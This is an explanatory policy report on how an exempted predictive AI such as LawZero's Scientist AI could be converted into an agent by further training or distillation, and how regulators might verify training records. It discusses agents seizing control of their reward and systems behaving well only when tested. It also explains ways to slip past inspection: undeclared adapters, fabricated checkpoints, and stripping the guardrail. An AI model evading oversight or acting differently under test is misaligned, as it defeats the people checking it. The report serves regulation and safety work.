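# How an exempted predictive AI model can become an agent after training, and how to guard against it

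## Predictive models, agents and the case for an exemption

A predictive AI model estimates what is true or what someone will observe, while an AI agent chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Many researchers who fear that people could lose control of advanced AI see the danger mainly in agents, and some of them would forbid the most capable agents but let developers keep building predictors. Under such an exemption, the regulator examines how a developer trained a model and, if the training aimed only at accurate prediction, allows the model under rules that would otherwise block it.

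But a finished model is a file, and anyone who has the file can train it further. Someone who doesn't have the file but can query the model can train a different model on its answers. Either way, the resulting model may be an agent, and the regulator's finding about the original training does not apply to it. Conversion means producing an agent from an exempted predictor by either route.

### Weights, training and computing power

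A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model consists of these weights and a comparatively short program that does the arithmetic, and anyone who has both can run it.

In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the network an enormous body of data, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch so that the network's predictions come closer to the data. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and adjusts them further on a smaller body of data, so it keeps most of what pre-training put there.

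Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer for the model to copy. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score can depend on the output's effects, such as winning a game or satisfying a customer, which is why developers use this method to make agents. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require the other model's weights.

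The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The Llama run was about four thousand times larger than that.

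### The Scientist AI Predictor

The most developed proposal for a powerful model that only predicts is Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and gives the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs 0.05.

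A language model that receives that sentence also computes probabilities, but of which words are likely to come next. The difference comes from the training data. Before the Predictor is trained, a step that LawZero calls contextualization sorts the raw material into two kinds of record. It records direct measurements, proved theorems and the results of executed code as facts. It records nearly everything else as communication acts, each stating that a certain person wrote certain words in a certain place. If an article predicts 1.5°C of warming by 2035, the Predictor's data show that its author made the prediction, and the Predictor estimates from the rest of the evidence how likely the prediction is to be true.

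A model could pick up goals from the text it is trained on. Human writing is full of people who want things, bargain, flatter and lie, and a model that learns to continue such writing learns to imitate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this by having the Predictor treat expressions of goals as evidence to be explained rather than as a pattern to reproduce.

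Their other requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal may depend on what the model's answers bring about. A forecaster whose score depends on events that the forecast can influence has a reason to influence them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to forecast Brazil's results, and who can forecast a defeat and then throw the match. The Predictor's score depends only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, so training never favours one version of the model over another because of what followed from its answers. The Predictor may still forecast consequences when asked, including those of publishing its own answers. The 2026 paper adds a theorem that, on stated assumptions, bounds the chance that such training produces a dangerous Predictor.

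LawZero describes the Predictor as disinterested rather than benevolent. It can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but the principle does not guide its own behavior. A guardrail in the surrounding software withholds an answer when the estimated risk of harm is too high. This matters for an exemption because anyone who obtains the weights without that software has a model that answers every question, including dangerous ones.

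### Why rules might restrict agents and spare predictors

The best-known version of the argument for singling out agents is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* whose co-authors include Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents. Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast, gave the article's definition of these when he interviewed Michael Cohen in 2024. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learner with a long horizon. If such a system is very capable and people control its reward, the plan that secures the most reward is one that takes away their control, because they might at some point withhold the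 reward.

Cohen argues that testing can't be relied on to catch this. A valid test would have to give the system a real opportunity to escape control, which is too dangerous, and a fake opportunity works only until some system recognises it as fake and behaves well during the test. Years of successful tests on weaker systems would then be little evidence about the first system able to recognise the test. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments put stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. A database abstract of the article summarises the proposed measures as mandatory reporting and production controls.

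This prohibition applies only to a system that is both a long-term planning agent and dangerously capable. Osogami points out that the article's only specific criterion for dangerous capability is the computing power used in training. A large Predictor could easily meet that criterion, so it falls outside the prohibition only because nobody designed it to prefer plans that serve a goal, which means it isn't a long-term planning agent. But it would be strange if the controls on resources covered chips and not the finished model, since a model that already contains a detailed understanding of the world would save an agent-builder a great deal of work.

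*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for treating the two kinds of system differently. It divides agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). The paper argues that a system needs all three to pose a risk of loss of control, so a developer could avoid that risk by keeping intelligence and removing one of the others. Scientist AI removes goal-directedness and, as a second precaution, restricts affordances to outputting probabilities. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph) likewise treats agency as separate from intelligence, and as something regulators could measure and control directly.

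Leaving room for predictors could also make a ban on agents easier to adopt. The 2025 paper suggests that countries would agree to a ban more readily if people could still get many of the expected benefits of AI without agents. According to the paper, Scientist AI would help with scientific research and serve as a check on the agents that others build anyway. Cohen accepts that a rule based on computing power would also catch harmless systems, and told Kraus that regulators could reduce the damage if they "give a pass" to systems that are basically pure imitations of humans.

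That last suggestion shows how much the wording of an exemption matters. Cohen thinks that an imitator of humans, however good, will not use its abilities for radically superhuman activities. But the 2025 paper, on which Cohen is second author, warns that a model trained on human text may absorb human goals such as self-preservation, and that many fast copies working together could outdo the people they imitate. An ordinary language model fresh from pre-training is also trained only to predict, so a clause written for the Scientist AI Predictor that mentioned only predictive training would exempt that model too.

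The rules and draft rules that count computing power do not distinguish between predictive models and agents. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, whether it predicts or acts. The MIRI draft also caps training by FLOP, but it lets the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general deems safe. Predictive models are not on the list, although a developer could apply under the last category. These exceptions share a limited field of use rather than an absence of goals, since a self-driving car is an agent, though a narrow one.

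The applicant might well be refused. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress in general AI capabilities, and they worry in particular about AI that speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues foresee Scientist AI helping, among other things, to build still smarter systems more safely. They consider this a benefit, but a regulator applying the MIRI draft could treat it as grounds for refusal. The case for an exemption is therefore stronger for someone who thinks the danger lies in an AI's goals than for someone who thinks it lies in general capability, whoever directs it.

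### From predictor to agent

Even if the argument about goals is right, a Scientist AI could still be "turned into an agent, intentionally or inadvertently", as Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper. In their example, a user who needs no access to the weights writes a program that queries the model about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, feeds the resulting observations back in, and repeats. The model still only estimates probabilities, but the loop as a whole pursues the goal. They propose guardrails against this, but add that technical solutions alone cannot deal with such risks, which also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties. The guarantees in the 2026 paper have the same limit, because they cover goals that arise inside the Predictor but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agentic software built around it.

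Outside software of this sort does not change the model, so the regulator's finding about its training stays true. A company that serves the model over a network can also watch for suspicious sequences of questions and refuse to answer them. Conversion undermines an exemption more. Further training replaces the weights that the regulator examined, and a person who trains a private copy can leave out the guardrail without telling anyone. Distillation leaves the original weights unchanged in the developer's data centre, so every inspection of them finds nothing wrong, even though a new model elsewhere is now an agent.

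The three pillars suggest why conversion is plausible. A Predictor already has the knowledge that a model acquires in pre-training, but it lacks a goal and the means to act. Developers routinely give language models a goal afterwards. According to the 2025 paper, a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but it typically becomes so through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning from human ratings. In the interview with Kraus, Cohen raised a similar possibility about models that imitate humans. Predicting exactly what a person will write may take more intelligence than the person used to write it. Most of that extra intelligence is unused while the model only imitates, and retraining it toward another objective might "unlock these latent capabilities", though Cohen was not sure how easy this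 would be.

The uncertainty is even greater for a Scientist AI. Its Predictor outputs a probability rather than text and learns from different data than a language model does, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. The experiments relevant to conversion used ordinary language models. These models are the closest available comparison, but a regulator who relies on the experiments has to check whether each result would carry over to the Predictor.

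## What a check at training time proves about the model

When a regulator exempts a Predictor, its finding may contain three separate claims. The first is that the developer trained the model with the stated data, objective and amount of computing power. The second is that the model's weights are exactly the ones that training run produced. The third is that the model does not pursue goals. An inspector needs different evidence for each claim, and a later change to the weights affects each one differently.

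Nothing that happens later changes the facts about the original training run. If someone spends another week training the model to earn rewards, it is still true that the developer first trained it on a fixed dataset to predict accurately. But that is now only the first part of the new model's history, and anyone who takes it for the full history will be misled.

The inspector can confirm that a later model is the one checked only if its weights are an exact copy. To test this, the inspector can record a hash of the original weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and later compare it with the hash of the other file. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not by how much. Storing the same weights at lower numerical precision changes the hash, just as retraining does.

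A check at training time no longer supports a claim about the model's behaviour once the weights change, because the inspector examined the old weights. This is true even if the inspector tested the model thoroughly or audited its internal workings.

The claim that a Scientist AI's Predictor is unlikely to be dangerous rests mostly on the claim that the developer trained it in a certain way. Bengio and colleagues expressed this inference mathematically in their 2026 paper, which makes it possible to see where the inference stops applying.

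### What consequence-invariant training requires

The 2026 paper gives two versions of the requirement that training be consequence-invariant. The plainer one restricts how the developer trains. The objective, the way weights are updated and the way the developer chooses which saved version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences have happened or the developer only predicts or hopes for them.

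An inspector can check most of this by reading the training code, but the choice between saved versions may not appear there. A developer who tries two Predictors on customers and keeps the one that brought in more revenue has broken the rule, even if both were trained correctly.

The stricter version requires a symmetry: training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way. This applies to any relabelling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior, meaning the probabilities that the Predictor's designers assume before they look at any data. The paper gives the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where a forecast of a rise makes a rise more likely. Swapping up and down is a valid relabelling. A Predictor with this symmetry can't use its forecasts to drive the number to +10 from both above and below, because any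 pull toward +10 comes with an equal pull toward −10. It could still drive the number toward zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues admit that the symmetry is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from the finished model's answers to questions. They also leave the exact relation between the two versions to future work. For now, an inspector can realistically certify only the rule about training, and only on the developer's premises.

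### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, starts from a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The theorem then sorts all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with about the same training error, and uses two quantities:

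- **R_shell** describes Predictors before training, when their weights are random. Some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
- **C_bad** describes what training does to those fractions. It is a cap on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band, at any point in the run.

The probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell. At the start, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad. The overall probability is a weighted average of the resulting fractions, so it can't exceed the same product.

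The hard part is showing that the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to seriously harm 100 users it would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

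The paper offers this figure only for a sense of scale, and it is doubtful that the errors are independent. A Predictor that misunderstood a single concept, such as emotional dependence, might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The paper argues that a misunderstanding that happened to match the harm would be rare, and would tend to conflict with the Predictor's answers to related questions, a conflict that training penalises. This is plausible, but the paper does not establish it for any specific harm.

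Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad. If no training signal depends on consequences, nothing directs training toward the dangerous Predictors, and it could concentrate on them only through an accidental correlation. The theorem itself needs only the cap, not consequence-invariance. An inspector who confirms that training was consequence-invariant has therefore confirmed a reason to expect a small C_bad, but hasn't measured it. According to the paper, neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but a failed search would not prove the value correct.

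### What later training does to the bound

Some invented numbers show how the bound fails. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in ten million.

Suppose someone takes the finished Predictor and trains it further with rewards for bringing about the harmful event, until nearly every model this procedure produces is dangerous. If we treat the original and later training as one process, the dangerous fraction in at least one band has risen from at most one in a billion to almost one, so C_bad must be about a billion or more. The product is then about one or more, and since no probability exceeds one, the bound no longer rules anything out.

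A changed model isn't necessarily dangerous. Someone might fine-tune the Predictor on another year of weather measurements, with the same objective, and get a model as harmless as the original. The regulator would no longer have grounds for believing the model safe, but the change wouldn't be evidence that it is dangerous.

The 2026 paper doesn't analyse any further training of a finished Predictor. It mentions fine-tuning only as a possible experiment, in which researchers would turn an ordinary language model into a Predictor. Its closest discussion is a warning that training the Predictor on its own interactions with the world, with feedback on what followed, "leaves the setting analyzed here". Under the paper's approach, developers can still use observations made after deployment by adding them, as ordinary records, to a larger dataset for a later training run. A cautious regulator would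 treat any such run as a new application, because the paper doesn't indicate how much later training a model could undergo before the original finding stopped applying.

### The guardrail is not in the weights

The guarantee about behaviour can also stop holding even if the weights don't change, because the theorem defines a dangerous Predictor by what happens when it runs behind its guardrail.

LawZero illustrates the guardrail with an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. Before releasing this answer, the surrounding software, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, has the Predictor estimate how likely harm is if the user receives the answer and if the user doesn't. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer causes harm. This is too high for the Scaffold to release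 the answer, so it returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Someone who runs the weights without the Scaffold gets the 55%. The hash of the weights still matches and the training history is still accurate, but the theorem doesn't cover that deployment. An exemption that relies on the theorem should therefore specify the Scaffold and its threshold as well as the weights.

Even with the Scaffold in place, many answers that are each acceptable could add up to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the limit overall, and they say this assumption needs to be checked for each deployment. If a company exempted for a small research service opens that service to millions of users, somebody has to check the assumption again.

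The paper also puts several problems out of scope. Besides deliberate misuse and agentic systems built on the Predictor, these include:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- adversarial queries;
- datasets that someone has engineered to steer the result;
- several Predictors interacting with one another.

### Tying the training record to the weights

So far, this section has assumed that the inspector knows how the developer trained the model, but a dishonest developer could train one way and document another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, argues that repeating the training to compare the results is unworkable, partly because the inspector would need as much computing power as the original run. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small rounding differences in the hardware make two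 runs drift apart.

Researchers have instead proposed checking samples of the training run. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and publishes hashes of them. The inspector later picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats them, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already described a version in which a tree of hashes covers the training data, so the developer can show the inspector the data for one stretch and keep the rest private.

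Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a more demanding goal called Proof-of-Training-Data. The inspector should be able to tell which data produced a given set of weights, even if the developer spends far more on cheating than on training. Under their protocol, the inspector repeats stretches of the training and runs two other checks.

One check requires the developer to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. This prevents the developer from working backwards from finished weights to an innocent-looking dataset, because changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints. The other check tests whether a checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that supposedly came just before it, as a model is for a while after training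 on a text. If it isn't, the developer probably invented the checkpoint.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. The two new checks took as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training, not counting repeated stretches of training. They caught checkpoints spliced together from two different runs and fake checkpoints interpolated between real ones. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one of the 18 stretches, the memory check missed it, because the inspector can't test for undeclared data. But the weights had changed suspiciously much in that stretch, and repeating it confirmed the cheating.

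The protocol, by its authors' own account, doesn't catch a modest amount of extra data added in a few stretches of training, or small direct edits to the weights. It also requires the developer to hand over confidential data and code, and the inspector to have hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, because it requires the training data to be known in advance. This is less of a problem for a Predictor, which learns from a fixed dataset. But a companion model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements during the Predictor's training, and the Predictor learns partly from its own estimates of whether those statements are true. An inspector would have to reproduce that process too, and the experiments on language models don't show how well this would work.

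### How much sampling is enough

A developer who wants to hide a little reward-based training in a long run needs to falsify only a small part of the record. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), if a fraction *s* of the run's stretches is fabricated and an inspector repeats *k* of them at random, the probability of repeating at least one fabricated stretch is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. An inspector who repeats 44 stretches has a 99% chance of catching a developer who fabricated a tenth of the run, but only about a 36% chance if the developer fabricated a hundredth. The formula assumes that the developer can't find out which stretches the inspector will choose until the checkpoints are fixed.

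Verification with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the inspector trains a reference model for comparison. The models had at most 500,000 weights, so this demonstrates the method only at a very small scale. The researchers also compared repeating stretches of training with statistical checks on the training record, which take less compute. No statistical detector they tried could distinguish a fabricated record from a genuine one if the fabricated record reused real statistics.

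*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical scheme so far. A program running alongside the training adds a signed record to a chain after every update. Each record contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update, and the weights after one update must match the weights before the next. A developer therefore can't insert an extra update between two records without falsifying the records. The program also repeats about 1% of the updates, which it chooses only after recording their results.

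Because the program samples a fixed share of updates, the developer's risk depends on the number of false updates, not on the length of the run. If 300 updates are false, the program has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them. If ten are false, the chance is about 10%. For the largest model that Liu and Sharma tested, which has two billion weights, the scheme made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Llama 3.1 405B is about two hundred times larger than that model.

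Their scheme also provides evidence that the weights file in hand came from the recorded run. The inspector computes the file's fingerprint and looks for it in the chain, along with a full hash of the checkpoint. A model that someone fine-tuned after the recorded run should fail this test. Liu and Sharma tried to change a small model's outputs while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the check detected every attempt they report.

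The main weakness is the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or extract its secret keys. That assumption may be reasonable for their use, a public leaderboard of research models. But an exemption for a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to the developer, who would have far more reason to break the program.

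Cryptography could remove the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews how much computation such proofs require. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of training an adapter (a small set of added weights) takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take roughly one and a half to three days. A developer might accept this delay for a short, declared update to an exempt model, but would be unlikely to accept it for the original training.

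Another kind of proof takes less computation but leaves out the training history. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a particular set of weights reaches a claimed score on the training objective, using test inputs that the auditor chooses. According to Xia and colleagues, the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But a model that has since learned to pursue a goal might still predict well enough to reach the score, so such a proof can't replace a record of the training.

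### What a perfect record would leave open

Even an unforgeable proof would show only that the developer ran a certain procedure on certain data. Someone still has to judge whether the procedure was consequence-invariant. Liu and Sharma designed their records so that an inspector can verify that the developer used the same training procedure throughout, without learning what it was. That protects trade secrets, but a regulator granting an exemption has to read the procedure. The regulator also has to examine the data, because a hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether contextualization correctly separated facts from things people merely said.

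A record of one training run also doesn't show that there were no others. The developer who trained two Predictors and chose between them by revenue could submit a flawless record of the one it chose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared uses of computing power as a separate task, both in the data centres a developer has declared and in any it hasn't.

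*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes fitting declared data centres with devices that record network traffic and having inspectors repeat random samples of the recorded work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists further options, including chips that attest to what they have run. With enough of this equipment, a regulator could be fairly confident that it knew everything a developer had done with an exempt model in those buildings, but the equipment would reveal nothing about a copy of the weights on someone else's machines.

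## How further training turns a predictor into an agent

Someone who has an exempt Predictor's weights can try to turn it into an agent by training it to choose actions, either by having it imitate records of good choices or by rewarding it for success. Scientist AI was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so the evidence on how well such training works comes from language models and small game-playing models.

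### Imitating records of actions

Supervised fine-tuning for an agent starts with records of an expert doing a task. For a research assistant, a record might contain a question, the first search, the page that came back, a second search and the final answer. At each point where the expert acted, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives the expert's action a higher probability. Training usually doesn't teach the model to predict the search results, because the search engine will supply them.

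The objective is the same as in pre-training. If the model gives probability *p* to the action the expert took, its loss is −log *p*. An inspector who read only the training code would therefore see an ordinary prediction objective, even though a program will later carry out the predicted actions.

The choice of training records can also give a model a goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes STaR, a method in which a language model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the attempts that succeeded. Every step of that training is imitation, but keeping only the successful attempts rewards success. If success means an effect in the world, such as a completed sale, this filtering breaks the rule of consequence-invariance. So the inspector needs to know where the records came from and why the developer kept them.

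### Rewarding success

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the usual ways to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning: exact checks such as unit tests and proof checkers, a second model trained as a judge, or both.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a common version in which the model tries each question eight times and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If two attempts succeed and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two successes more likely, because they are 0.75 above the average, and the six failures less likely, because they are 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

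Developers often hold the model close to its original version, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities while chasing the reward. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a number β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The probabilities that do best under this combined objective have a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

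Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model gives an action a 1% chance, the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for every other, and β is 0.1. The rewarded action gets a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220. The other actions together keep their weight of 0.99. The rewarded action's new probability is 220 ÷ 220.99, or about 99.6%.

The reward has added 1/β, which is 10 here, to the action's log-odds. If β were 1, the reward would add 1, and the action's probability would rise from 1% to 2.7%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) notes that the penalty is optional. Someone who wants an agent can make β as small as they like. An action that starts with a one-in-a-million chance would rise to 2.2% when β is 0.1, and to 99.8% when β is 0.05.

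The formula describes where training would end up if it ran perfectly, but real training can only reward actions that the model tries. An action with a 1% chance turns up at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. A one-in-a-million action would almost never turn up, and an action with zero probability stays at zero however large the reward. So developers often fine-tune the model on records of good actions first, which makes it try those actions often enough for training to reward them.

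### Adapters

Neither method has to change the original weights file. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and each matrix *W* multiplies an input *x* to give an output *Wx*. An adapter leaves *W* unchanged and adds a correction, so the output becomes *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much thinner matrices. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67,108,864 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 131,072 numbers, so the adapter adds 262,144, about 0.4% as many as *W*. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for *W*. But the correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions.

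Zhai and colleagues turned a language model with seven billion weights into an agent by training adapters for it. During the reward training, they switched the adapter off to get the original model for the KL penalty, so one weights file served as both the starting model and the agent.

An inspector who relies on a hash could miss an undeclared adapter, because the original file's hash still matches when the company runs it with one. The inspector therefore has to check everything the program loads. The company could also add *BA* to *W* and save the result as a new weights file, which would have a different hash.

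### Why a builder would bother to train

An agent-builder could skip further training and write a program that does whatever the model predicts a capable person would do. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) identified two reasons why such an agent does badly even if the model predicts perfectly.

The first, which earlier researchers had named auto-suggestive delusion, arises when the people in the data knew something that the data leave out. For example, a stock trader with private information might buy before every rise and sell before every fall. A model trained on the trades without that information learns, correctly, that the trader's trades are always profitable. When a program acts on the model's predictions, it buys or sells at random because the model lacks the private information. The model then treats the program's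 purchase as evidence that the price is about to rise.

The second, predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the agent's own later moves. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a card player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, opening with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a diamond opening wins only a quarter of the time, because most of them pick a heart later. A model trained on their games therefore learns that two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. An agent that copies the winners opens with a heart two times in three, even though after a diamond it would pick two more diamonds and win.

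Training on the agent's own games corrects this. The agent always wins after opening with a diamond, so diamonds make up a larger share of its wins than of its openings. Each time it retrains on its wins, the odds of a diamond opening double, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1, and so on. After five rounds, the agent opens with a diamond 94% of the time. Douglas and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining leads to the best possible play in any game with finitely many states, actions and turns, as long as the starting model gives every action a nonzero probability.

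They tested both repairs on small models. They tested the repair for the delusion on a padlock game with 15 switches and a secret code. The first ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied. The experts in the training data always knew the full code. The trained model wrongly expected the lock to open after its own guesses. Fine-tuning it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, cut a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which it found the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play found the code in 0.05% of games, so nearly all of the skill came from predicting experts.

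To study incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play the moves it predicted a winner would make. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the model averaged 0.71 when moving first against a random opponent, and 0.83 after two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games. But their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily and was slightly higher at the end than at the start. The theory guarantees a fall only in the long run, so the experiment shows that play improved but does not confirm that lower incoherence was the cause.

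These were toy games, and large language models may behave differently. The argument is still a plausible reason to expect that training the model to act would produce a better agent than writing a program that only queries it.

### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a predictor new abilities or only brings out those it already has. If it only brings out existing abilities, a regulator could estimate how capable a converted agent would be by testing the predictor.

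Researchers usually measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models on mathematics before and after reward training. The reward-trained models did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This suggests that training made correct solutions more frequent but added no new ones, and even removed some. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites later work by Morris and colleagues that supports the same conclusion.

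*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@*k* gives credit for luck, since a model with a hundred attempts at a problem may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The paper found that reward training helped at every number of attempts when an attempt counted as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right.

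*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple sub-tasks can produce solutions to complex ones that the original model lacked. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so in any ordinary test it would appear unable to do it. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time without having learned any new steps. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call this a new ability.

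Zhai and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to agents, because their model had to use a search tool. They trained one copy by imitation and another by reward on the same 200 questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The models differed most clearly on 100 questions that required a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The original model solved 77, the reward-trained one 81, and the imitation-trained one 73. Reward training made no overall difference on mathematics without the tool.

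The reward-trained model did only slightly better than the original. It solved five chained questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The evidence that reward training worked better than imitation training is stronger: the reward-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained one couldn't, and failed one that the imitation-trained one solved. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies it already had, and improved its use of search results more than its choice of searches. Their starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only to predict would respond.

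Both views weaken the case for an exemption. If reward training brings out abilities the Predictor already has, a more knowledgeable Predictor makes a more capable agent, and a small amount of training may be enough. If reward training creates new abilities, tests of the Predictor will underestimate the agent. A regulator could at least give the Predictor hundreds of attempts at each task instead of one, which would reveal abilities it shows only rarely, but should treat the result as a minimum for what the agent could do.

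### Would a Scientist AI be harder to convert?

A language model writes text, and a program can easily treat some of that text as commands. The Scientist AI Predictor instead gives a single probability for a given statement, so someone building an agent must first find a way to get actions from it.

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a good Predictor would keep the information needed to predict text. For any unfinished text, one can write a statement for each possible next token that is true if that token comes next, and the probabilities of these statements are what a language model outputs. They say an implementation should achieve this, but they have not tested it. Generating text this way would also be slow. With 100,000 possible tokens, a program that found the next token by repeatedly checking which half of the remaining list contained it would need about 17 queries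 per token.

Someone with the weights could instead replace the network's last layer, which outputs a single probability, with one that outputs a number for every token or action, and then fine-tune the model. Developers do the reverse when they turn a language model into a judge that outputs a single score. Bengio and colleagues expect a Predictor to use the same architectures as language models, so replacing the layer should be straightforward, though nobody knows how much fine-tuning the model would need.

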